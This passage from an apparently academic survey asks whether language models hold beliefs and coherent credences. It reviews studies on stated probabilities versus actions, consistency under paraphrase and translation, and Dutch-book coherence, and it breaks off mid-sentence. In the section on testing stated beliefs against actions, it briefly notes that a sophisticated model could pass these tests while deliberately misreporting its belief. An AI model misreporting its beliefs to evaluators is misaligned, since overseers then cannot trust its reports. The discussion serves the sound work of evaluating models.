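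To find out how finely the model distinguishes between propositions, researchers would have to vary the claim as well. They could infer z from prompts about "chronic kidney disease" and use it to predict decisions about a paraphrase. If the predictions were as accurate as for the original wording, the belief would extend beyond that wording. They could also ask about "some kidney disease", which should never get a lower z than "chronic kidney disease".

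The cases create another ambiguity because many claims about a patient become more or less probable together. A number that measured general ill health might rank the patients in nearly the same order as the probability of kidney disease. The prompts with explicit thresholds help distinguish the two, because following them requires an estimate on the right scale.

The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model could have made a new estimate of the probability each time and compared it with the threshold. The results therefore don't show that the model had a stored belief about the patient before it started to reason, though this doesn't matter to an interpretationist, who is interested in the pattern of behaviour.

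### Testing stated beliefs against actions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a related test that doesn't assume a model has any particular preferences. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The stated probability counts as the belief behind the action only if it meets two conditions.

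The first condition is that the stated probability should contain all the relevant information the model used. Suppose a model gives patients in two groups a 20% probability of being sick, but diagnoses only one group with the disease. If that group turns out to be sick more often, the model acted on information that its stated probability left out. A model that chose both its probabilities and its actions at random would meet this condition, so the second condition is that, as the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is sick.

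Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but by different amounts. Knowing the model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. On the second test, choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly violated the condition in one.

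If a model passes both tests, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some nearly rational agent who holds the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues describe this as failing to falsify the report, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its belief. A model can also pass even if its probabilities are incoherent. The probability that a patient is sick should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible result of a further medical test, weighted by how likely each result is. Models often violated this rule, and those that did well on the tests of action didn't necessarily follow it better.

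### When several interpretations fit

Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that behaviour can leave meaning undetermined. A linguist who hears speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears might translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit". Both could fit everything the speakers say, with suitable changes to the rest of the translation. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises the same objection about AI. If incompatible sets of beliefs fit a system's behaviour equally well, a list of its beliefs depends partly on the interpreter's choices.

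Different combinations of belief and desire can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model accepts a bet on April 1912 only when it can gain more than 2 points for each point it risks. It may have a credence of 1/3 and weigh gains and losses equally, or it may have a credence of 1/2 and weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. If we let its preferences vary from case to case, we can explain any behaviour by saying the model prefers whatever it does. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by requiring preferences to depend only on the action and the outcome.

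Another problem is specific to systems that learn from text. When a model answers that the *Titanic* sank in 1912, it might believe that the ship sank then, or only that reliable sources give that date. These are different propositions because sources can be wrong, but a model would answer most history questions the same way whichever it believed. Chalmers calls the question of whether language models' attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world "tricky", though he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world.

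More varied evidence can settle some of these cases. A loss-averse model should be reluctant to bet but should still follow an instruction to act when its confidence is above 33.3%, since no points are at stake. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study behaved similarly in both conditions, which counts against loss aversion as an explanation for their behaviour. A researcher could separate a belief about the ship from a belief about sources by asking the model to suppose that every record of the date was forged. The test is whether the model then treats the date of the sinking as a separate question from what the records say.

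Interpreters can also restrict which explanations they accept. Wilder argues that any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences, so we need a standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances. That is reasonable, but part of the answer then comes from the standard. For example, an interpreter who requires perfect logic will attribute the same credence to logically equivalent claims, so this result isn't a discovery about the model.

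Another option is to look inside the system, as Lewis's version allows. Chalmers notes that theories based only on how a system uses a state often leave the state's content undetermined, and that many philosophers now also consider what information the state carries. Researchers can examine the inside of a language model much more easily than a human brain, so internal evidence could rule out many interpretations. Using it means giving up the strict view that only outward behaviour matters. The discussion of probes covers what an internal state must do to count as a belief.

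Davidson accepted some indeterminacy. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without conflicting. The comparison works well when two interpretations differ only in how they describe the same pattern, but it is less satisfactory when they differ on whether a model's statement contradicts its belief, because that determines whether the statement could be a lie.

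### Whose belief it is

Explaining behaviour by a belief also requires us to decide which behaviour belongs to the same believer. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarises Chalmers's view that a user is best understood as talking to an entity tied to a single conversation. Chalmers thinks the weights are a poor candidate because they are only numbers and can't compute anything by themselves. He also thinks a particular piece of hardware is a poor candidate, because it serves many users and a conversation can move between machines.

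Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model trained on text by people who disagree has no beliefs as a whole, and that beliefs belong only to the authors it imitates. He trained a small network on 10,000 artificial encyclopedia articles. Some authors believed one set of claims, some another, and some both, including the contradictions. The network's own articles contradicted one another, but 64% of them were consistent with an author who believed only one set. A classifier could also identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. This argument applies most directly to base models, since post-training gives an assistant a more uniform character. Even so, Wilder asks whether an assistant that adopts several personas is one believer or a platform for many.

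Smolin and Wilder measured how much beliefs differ between conversations with the same model. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same reasoning as the decision.

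A change of believer can therefore look like a change of proposition. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 to "the *Titanic* sank in 1912" in one conversation and 0.65 to "the *Titanic* went down in 1912" in another. It may be treating the two sentences as different claims, or it may have reasoned differently in the two conversations. To find out which, a researcher can let the model reason once, copy that conversation several times, and ask about one sentence in some copies and the other in the rest. If the gap remains, and recurs when the researcher repeats the procedure with new reasoning, the wording is causing it.

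## Does confidence stay the same when the wording changes?

In the earlier example, a model's score for the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* was 0.73 after one wording of the question and 0.61 after another. The string view allows this, but if confidence attaches to meanings, the two numbers should be equal. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* makes this a formal condition:

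c([x], [y]) = c([x′], [y]) whenever [x] = [x′]

Here x and x′ are wordings of a question, y is an answer, and the brackets stand for everything with the same meaning.

If a model's confidence often shifted when the wording of a question changed but its meaning didn't, that would count against the paraphrase view. The string view could still be true even if confidence never shifted, because people usually give the same answer however someone phrases a question, and a network that forecasts text well should do so too.

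### ParaRel

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models fill in the same answer when a factual statement is reworded. Their test, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___". Graduate students judged whether pairs of patterns were paraphrases, and 95.5% of their judgments matched the researchers'.

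They used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, older models that fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. For a fact with n patterns, they compared the model's top answers for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of patterns and defined consistency as the share of pairs with matching answers. To make the task easier, they let the models choose only among suitable answers, such as cities for birthplaces.

Consistency was still only 49.8% to 61.1%. The most consistent model, a large version of BERT, reached 92% for capital cities but 44% for who owns what. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with "Amsterdam", but gave "Madagascar" for "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" and "Luxembourg" for "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person". It was more consistent on facts that it got right in at least one wording (65.2%) than on the rest (48.1%). Elazar and colleagues took the top answer each time rather than sampling,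 so chance can't explain these mismatches.

However, ParaRel measures whether a model's answers stay the same, not whether its confidence does. A model whose probability for the right answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49 may fail the test, while one whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 passes. Consistency is also easy to achieve without knowledge. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

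Training can also make a model more consistent across paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues trained a smaller BERT model further on three kinds of fact, penalizing it whenever its probabilities differed between paraphrases. Its consistency on other kinds of fact rose from 58.2% to 64.0%. A model that passes a consistency test may therefore have learned to treat paraphrases alike in general.

### Rewording questions and instructions

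Later studies applied the same idea to models that follow instructions. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, gave two 7-billion-parameter models about 600 multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered the original questions and versions reworded by the other model, with the same answer options and no random sampling. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the reworded questions.

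The drop in accuracy understates how many answers changed, because some went from wrong to right. If 12 of 100 answers become wrong and 4 become right, accuracy falls by only 0.08 although 16 answers have changed. But Navarro Carranza found that some paraphrases added or left out information, so part of the drop may come from asking a different question. He also suggests that the models may have memorised some of the original questions during training. If so, rewording a question would remove a cue to memory even if its meaning stayed the same.

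*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared 13 model configurations. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points after rewording, with no clear relation to how capable the model was. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b all started at 94% to 95% and ended at 89% to 90%. Faulty paraphrases may also explain this result. If about 5% of the paraphrases had changed the correct answer, every good model would lose about 5 points.

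Xia and colleagues gave 11 models ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and calculated how much each confidence score varied. They measured robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation. On two sets of questions, ten methods of measuring confidence scored between 0.89 and 0.99, so the average standard deviation was between 0.01 and 0.11. P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when judging its own answer, scored 0.95 on one set and 0.93 on the other.

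This was a mild test because the question never changed, and a reworded instruction counted only if it led to an equivalent answer. That excluded the cases where rewording mattered most. As with stability, a score that barely changes, whatever the input, will also do well.

Confidence in some answers can also change a lot even when the average change is small. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answers of a DeepSeek model and a Sonnet model fixed and asked for P(True) again with equivalent prompts. P(True) changed by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, but it changed by at least 0.2 for 4.0% to 9.1% of answers, depending on the model and prompt. It crossed 0.8 for a similar share. If an application hides answers that score below 0.8, the wording of a prompt that users never see would determine whether they get those answers.

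### Rewording and reordering evidence

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, illustrates how string probabilities can change while confidence in a meaning does not. Suppose that a model reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable string has changed, but the two probabilities still add up to 0.60, which is the model's confidence that the case is urgent.

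Dixon tested this by giving two small OpenAI models evidence about artificial situations whose correct probabilities he could calculate exactly. He added up the models' probabilities for phrases with the same meaning and used separate examples to convert the totals into estimates. After a paraphrase, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. When he merely put the evidence before the definitions of the possible states, those figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%.

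The models' estimates did depend on their input. When Dixon replaced a piece of evidence with one that pointed the other way, the estimates moved in the right direction 95.8% and 100% of the time. The study was small, with 24 situations for the paraphrases and 12 for the contradictory evidence.

The effect of order is a difficulty for any view that confidence attaches to meaning, since both versions contain the same information. The effect might arise because the models process text from left to right, so a model given the definitions first can use them to interpret each piece of evidence. In that case, order affects how well the model uses the evidence, and the two estimates could still be about the same proposition.

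### Do stronger models change less?

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions, and separately introduced typos, stray spaces and other damage to words. This table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each type:

| Model | Paraphrase | Damage to words |
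| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, which they ran with almost no reasoning. They suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to read than the original questions, which would hide some of the harm from rewording. Llama 3.1 8B's loss was small, but its answers may still have changed, since gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others.

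The benefit of capability is clearer when studies measure whether individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the average share of answers that matched a model's most common answer rose from 84.0% for the smallest model to about 94% for the best. Letting the smallest model reason first raised its share to 88.9%. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 answered nearly all rephrasings of a yes-or-no question the same way, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity to wording falls as models in a series get larger, and that post-trained models are less sensitive than their base models.

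*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite position, that sensitivity does not disappear with scale, but it relies mostly on results from 2024. In one of them, the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The later results are better evidence about current models, although much stronger models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

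*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 11 variants of each of 12,000 instructions and found that higher average performance went with much smaller variation between variants (R² = 0.70). Part of this effect is arithmetic, because a model that is right 98% of the time has little room to vary. The most informative questions for a theory of confidence are those a strong model is unsure about, and easy benchmarks contain few of them.

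### Names and languages

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase and translate questions itself, so that each new version should mean the same as the original by the model's own standard. They then compared its answers to the two versions, and asked each original question twice to see how often answers differed by chance.

On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, answers to the same English question matched 88.9% of the time, but answers to a question and its paraphrase matched only 61.5% of the time. For example, GPT-3.5 named Brigitte Oertli as the women's bronze medallist of 1988 when asked the original question, but Karin Dedler when asked the paraphrase. Bad translation doesn't seem to explain the differences between languages. Native speakers judged the translated questions and instructions largely correct, and on tasks where professional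 translations were available, GPT-3.5 was usually slightly less consistent with them.

Ohmer and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 was less consistent when its first answer was wrong. This bears on the string view because a model could learn a correct answer separately from English and German text. If it wrongly names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both languages, a shared belief is a better explanation, since the English and German texts are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The lower consistency of wrong answers suggests that some of the agreement came from separate learning. GPT-3.5 also tended to do better when the language matched the subject. Its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost 4 points higher in Dutch than its average across languages.

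Bad translations can make a model look more inconsistent than it is. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) examined a test that translated sentence patterns and names separately. The Czech version asked for the "kapitál" of a country, which means financial capital. With a correct translation, the share of capitals that Llama 2 7B ranked first rose from 0.52 to 0.89. Changing the form of a person's name had a much smaller effect. Replacing the formal Russian order, as in "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", with the ordinary one raised scores by 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the kind of fact.

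Rewording a question within one language can also change answers in ways that look like an effect of language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a 62-statement political questionnaire by machine-translating it from English into German and back. Answers to the original and reworded statements had correlations of 0.79 to 0.97, but the rewording still moved four models' scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points on an economic scale from −10 to 10. A correlation can stay high when many answers shift in the same direction, so it is a poor test of whether confidence stays the same.

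Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* that even a good translation may change the proposition. In one survey, people read about someone who had learned to ski from books and videos but had never skied. Among English speakers, 19% said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers who answered in Japanese. In another case, where someone had gained the ability to sing well by artificial means and without training, 79% of English speakers said that the person knows how to sing, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers.

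A purely cultural explanation would need two large effects in opposite directions, so Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the English and Japanese expressions have different truth conditions. If they are right, a model with a credence of 0.2 in the English sentence and 0.7 in the Japanese one may not be mistaken. Pierre's case is different because he doesn't realise that "Londres" and "London" name the same city, whereas a bilingual speaker could know everything relevant about the skier and still answer differently in the two languages. The argument is plausible for "know how", but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 can name different medallists without making a mistake.

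### Three explanations of a shift

When a score changes with the wording, the model may still have a single credence that each wording measures imperfectly. Some of the error can come from how the answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods that reject correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. Scores varied much less when a language model judged the answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) replies that the judge may also be sensitive to wording, so researchers have to measure that too.

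*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states that wording can be treated as a source of error only if all the variants measure the same thing. For a credence, this means that the variants must be about the same proposition. Because the error model assumes this, researchers can't use the model to show that it is true.

The wordings may instead express two propositions. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which extended ParaRel to other languages, gives "was born in" and "is originally from" as patterns for the same fact. But someone born in Paris during a family holiday isn't originally from Paris. Two sentences can also be true in exactly the same circumstances without the model having learned this. Whether such sentences express different propositions depends on how finely we divide propositions,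 and the string view divides them as finely as possible.

The wording of a question can also be evidence about the answer. People may be more likely to ask "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" when there is some reason to doubt it. In the opening example, the odds that he directed the film fall from 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, after the plain question to 0.61/0.39, or about 1.6 to 1, after the "Is it true that" question. Bayes' rule produces this drop if the plain wording is equally common for true and false claims, and "Is it true that" is about 1.7 times as common for false claims as for true ones. A coherent model could then break the condition in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* by updating on the wording.

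Semenov and Sennrich found that Google Translate sometimes added a description, such as that *The Pianist* is a film, which seemed to help the model find the right answer. The tone of a question is less reliable evidence of the right answer. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared neutral prompts with sceptical prompts and appeals to authority. Accuracy varied with the tone, and larger models were not always more consistent.

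A model may also change what it reports without changing its credence. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model usually gave its answer a higher probability after one kind of follow-up message from the user, while its stated confidence stayed the same or fell. If the message did change the model's credence, at least one of these scores didn't track the change.

### Telling the explanations apart

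Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Test | Imperfect measurement | Two propositions | Wording as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask many times in each wording | The gap closes if the error is random | The gap remains | The gap remains |
| Ask whether the wordings are equivalent | The model says yes | The model says no or is unsure | The model says yes |
| Tell the model that a coin toss chose the wording | The gap is unchanged | The gap is unchanged | The gap shrinks |

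The test in the top row compares the variation within one wording with the variation between wordings. Total variance splits into two parts:

Var(score) = E[Var(score | wording)] + Var(E[score | wording])

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) calls these parts sampling uncertainty and paraphrase uncertainty. Estimating them takes many answers to each wording. If a model says "yes" 70% of the time whatever the wording, the share of "yes" in ten answers will still have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so two wordings can easily appear to differ. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat their estimate of the variance due to wording as an upper limit. That estimate is about half of the total variance for most of the open models, and it also includes the effect of typos and other damage to the prompts.

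Random sampling doesn't fully explain the inconsistency in older models. ParaRel involved no sampling, and GPT-3.5's agreement was 27 points lower across paraphrases than across repeats of the same question. The evidence for stronger models is thinner. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested four language models that judged responses according to written criteria. GPT-5.2 changed 2 of 96 verdicts when the request was repeated and 2 of 48 when the criteria were reworded. Across all four judges, the rates were 1.3% for repetition and 4.7% for rewording. This suggests that wording has a small effect, but there were only 14 changed verdicts. For most of the judges, reversing the order of the two responses mattered at least as much as rewording the criteria. It changed GPT-5.2's verdict in 3.5% of cases on one benchmark and 6.6% on another.

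Two larger studies test more wordings. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) combines 30 paraphrases of each question with four instructions and several sampling settings, which is enough to separate variation due to wording from variation due to sampling. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares ten repetitions of one prompt with 30 variants, but the variants also change the tone and the persona. A persona can indicate what kind of answer the user wants, so variation between these prompts isn't necessarily error.

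A gap that survives repetition could still be a measurement error, because a phrase may bias every score in the same direction. For example, "Is it true that" might make models answer "no" more often whatever the claim. If the phrase lowers scores for many unrelated claims, the gap is unlikely to come from a difference in propositions, but the phrase could still be either biasing the scores or serving as evidence about the claims. Telling the model that a coin toss chose the wording separates these two explanations, because a randomly chosen wording carries no information about the claim. This works only if the model treats that statement as true and uses it.

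Ohmer and colleagues come closest to testing whether the model accepts the equivalence, because GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases. But producing a paraphrase on request isn't the same as judging that two sentences must be true or false together. A more direct test would be to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether one sentence could be true and the other false, and then compare the confidence gaps for pairs it accepts as equivalent with those for pairs it rejects. Larger gaps for the rejected pairs would support the view that the model treats them as different propositions. Gaps for accepted pairs would be harder to interpret, since a model with fragmented beliefs might recognise the equivalence when given both sentences but not use it when given only one.

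The studies therefore show that wording affects scores, but they do little to establish whether the cause is bias, evidence or a difference in propositions. For simple facts, a difference in propositions is the least plausible explanation when the paraphrase is good. The average changes in P(True) were 0.04 to 0.08, small enough that the model could have a single credence that P(True) measures with a slight bias. For a minority of answers, P(True) changed by 0.2 or more. Repeating the coin-toss and equivalence tests on those answers would be more informative than another average over a whole benchmark.

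## Does confidence carry over to logical consequences?

On the third view, a model must be at least as confident that the *Titanic* sank in 1912 as that it sank in April 1912, regardless of how the claims are worded. The string view doesn't require this, and neither does pooling paraphrases, because the two claims differ in meaning as well as wording. So this prediction distinguishes the third view from the first two more clearly than any test of rewording can.

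### Two-step questions

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tests the prediction with a set of measures called C1. It starts from an ideal believer whose confidence in a group of equivalent answers is the total probability of the possible worlds where that group is correct:

c([x], [y]) = P(A_[x] = [y])

Here A_[x] is the correct answer to question x. Every question is about the same set of worlds, so confidence in one answer limits confidence in others, even across separate conversations. The paper examines whether models' scores could have come from any believer of this kind, without assuming that models are like this.

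The main experiment used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and compared three confidence scores. The first was the probability the model stated for its own answer. The second was P(True), rescaled so that the probabilities of "True" and "False" add up to 1. The third was sample agreement. The model answered each question 16 times at a temperature of 0.5, and an answer's score was the share of those 16 that the same model judged equivalent to it.

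The tests of logic used two-step questions, such as "In what year was the director of *Fight Club* born?" If a model is 0.8 confident that David Fincher directed the film and 0.9 confident of his birth year, its confidence in its answer to the full question should be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The model should also never be more confident in that answer than in its answer to the easier question "In what year was David Fincher born?" The other two tests checked whether confidence in all the different answers to a question added up to 1, and whether confidence stayed the same after a paraphrase.

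| Test | Measure | Sample agreement | Best reported result for the other two scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation | Average distance of the total from 1 | 0 | 4.132 |
| Conjunction | Average distance from the product | 0.257 | 0.060 |
| Entailment | Share of questions that break the rule | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| Paraphrase | Average change in confidence | 0.163 | 0.025 |

Sample agreement passes the first test automatically, because shares of 16 answers always add up to 1. It does badly on entailment. For almost a third of the questions, the model's answers agreed more on the full question than on the easier one.

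### Scores near certainty

Stated confidence was nearly always close to 1, which is the only reason it seems much more logical on the last three tests. If a model states a confidence of 1 in everything, the product rule holds (1 = 1 × 1), the full question can't score higher than the easier one, and paraphrasing changes nothing. P(True) was also usually close to 1, which made it look consistent on entailment and paraphrase, but on conjunction it missed the product by an average of 0.268, slightly more than sample agreement did. Constant high confidence fails the normalisation test. A model that gives six different answers to one question and states 0.99 for each has a total of 5.94, which is 4.94 too high. The average miss for stated confidence was 5.055. Stated confidence and P(True) also hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.559 and 0.596, compared with 0.825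 for sample agreement.

This makes it hard to tell whether larger models are more coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) qualified its finding that coherence rises with scale, because some of the rise came from models whose answers had become more extreme. Tests of yes-or-no belief avoid this problem but don't measure degrees of confidence. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked whether models that accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also accepted "Blackbirds have wings". They found no clear trend across OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral models, all of them now old. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) found that further training on code and mathematics made a model's beliefs more consistent as a conversation grew, but size alone did not. The models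 with that training also made more logical errors, however.

### What the 31% could mean

Two unrelated scores would break an inequality about half the time, so 31% is only modestly better than chance. Sampling noise may also account for many of the violations. Suppose the model's true rate of agreement is 0.7 on both the full question and the easier one, which breaks no rule. With 16 answers to each, the full question would still score higher about 42% of the time. The paper argues that noise isn't the cause, because inconsistency grew with more samples, but the figures it gives (a rise from 0.438 to 0.508 between 4 and 16 samples) are for paraphrases. It also reports that many of the drops in confidence on the easier question were large, which noise explains less well.

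A more basic difficulty is that the easier question gives the model the correct answer to the first step. Suppose a model is 95% confident that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club*, is certain that he was born in 1963, and is very unsure when Fincher was born. It should answer "1963" with a confidence of about 0.95 when asked for the director's year of birth, but it might answer "1962" with a confidence of 0.4 when asked for Fincher's. The model is wrong about the film, but its credences are coherent. Answering the full question correctly normally requires a correct answer to the easier one, but a model can believe that its own answer to the full question is right without being committed to anything about Fincher. Limiting the test to questions where the model already gets the first step right would remove most of these cases.

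Even a true violation doesn't prove that the model's credences are incoherent, because the spread of its answers may not match them. The paper replies that such a mismatch is as disqualifying as incoherence for any use that needs real probabilities. That is right for someone building a system on the scores. But the difference matters to the question of what confidence attaches to, because only incoherent credences count against the third view.

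The paper also reports results of the entailment test for five other models, with violation rates from 14% to 40%. The standard errors imply that each rate is based on only about 14 to 40 questions, so the differences between models are not very reliable. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its average distance from the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144, but barely changed its sensitivity to paraphrase.

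### Forecasts and guaranteed losses

Forecasts are a cleaner test, because the researcher can write questions whose logical relations don't depend on what the model gets right. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for probabilities of future events, with each question asked separately, and applied ten rules. Writing F for the forecast, three of them are:

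- **Negation:** F(P) + F(not P) = 1
- **Consequence:** F(P) ≤ F(Q) when P entails Q
- **Conditional:** F(P) · F(Q given P) = F(P and Q)

They measured violations by betting. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can sell it a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and a believer is open to one exactly when its credences break the laws of probability. Paleka and colleagues score each set of forecasts by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market using them as prices. For negation, with p = F(P) and q = F(not P), this works out as

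V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1 instead of 1, which gives a V of 0.010, the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, an error of the same size, but give a V of 0.057 because V weights errors more heavily when a forecast is near 0 or 1.

Paleka and colleagues found that, among forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, the more consistent ones were also more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 on some checks of conditional probability, while other checks gave little information. They also adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with its forecasts on related questions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks they had adjusted for, but not on other checks, and it did not make them more accurate. If the inconsistencies were only random noise around one coherent set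 of credences, combining related forecasts should have averaged out some of that noise, so this is modest evidence that the inconsistencies are more systematic.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* shows how the rules compare for a single model.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the same checks to Qwen3-8B. The average guaranteed profit was 0.010 for consequence, 0.030 for paraphrase and 0.043 for negation. The consequence figure is lowest partly because that check requires only an inequality, which is easier to satisfy than an equation. Training improved the model's forecasts and lowered the consequence and paraphrase figures to 0.003 and 0.020, but it raised the negation figure to 0.063.

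Stronger models still break the rules of probability, though often only slightly. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions about a stock's price, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit from betting against the model's probabilities averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked. It was at least 0.1% in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 1% in six. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%, so it does not explain the incoherence.

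### One chat or several

Whether a model has its earlier answers in context makes a large difference to how well its confidence carries over to logical consequences. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built sets of related claims from forecasting questions, such as whether a new Spider-Man film would score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They tested whether equivalent claims got equal probabilities, whether exhaustive alternatives added up to 1, and whether a claim ever got a higher probability than something it entailed. They tested each of three models on ten scenarios per rule.

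When each question had its own chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions shared a chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across chats.

That conclusion is plausible, but the contrast also has a more mundane explanation. A model's estimate of the same probability varies from chat to chat, and even a small inconsistency allows a Dutch book. Exact consistency across chats would therefore be surprising even from a model with a single stable credence. Within a chat, a model that has just written "30%" for a score of 95% or higher can write a larger number for a score of 90% or higher. This shows that it recognises the entailment, but not that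 its credences were consistent before it gave the first number. It would help to know whether the probabilities from separate chats scatter around those from the shared chat, as they should if both measure the same credence.

Filbry and colleagues also used the game Twenty Questions to test whether a model's probabilities stay coherent over time. They compared the model's probability for each animal with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own judgments about each answer. The two soon diverged without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

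### How far from coherence?

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, directly measured the size of violations, which a violation rate doesn't show, using probes instead of answers. In 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, they trained probes to classify statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as true, false or neither, and treated the probes' outputs as the model's probabilities. They did the same for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". In the three-valued logic they adopt, such a conditional is true only if P is true, so its probability of being true should never exceed P's.

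For each pair of statements, they calculated the smallest adjustment that would make all the probabilities fit one coherent system. Exact coherence was uncommon, but the median adjustment was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. This is more consistent with the small profits on stock forecasts than with the 31%. However, some of the coherence may come from the probes, because the labels used to train them on conditionals follow the same three-valued logic as the test.

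The paper's main measure is how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same high probability, but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" fairly plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. Dies and colleagues define the stability of a belief P as

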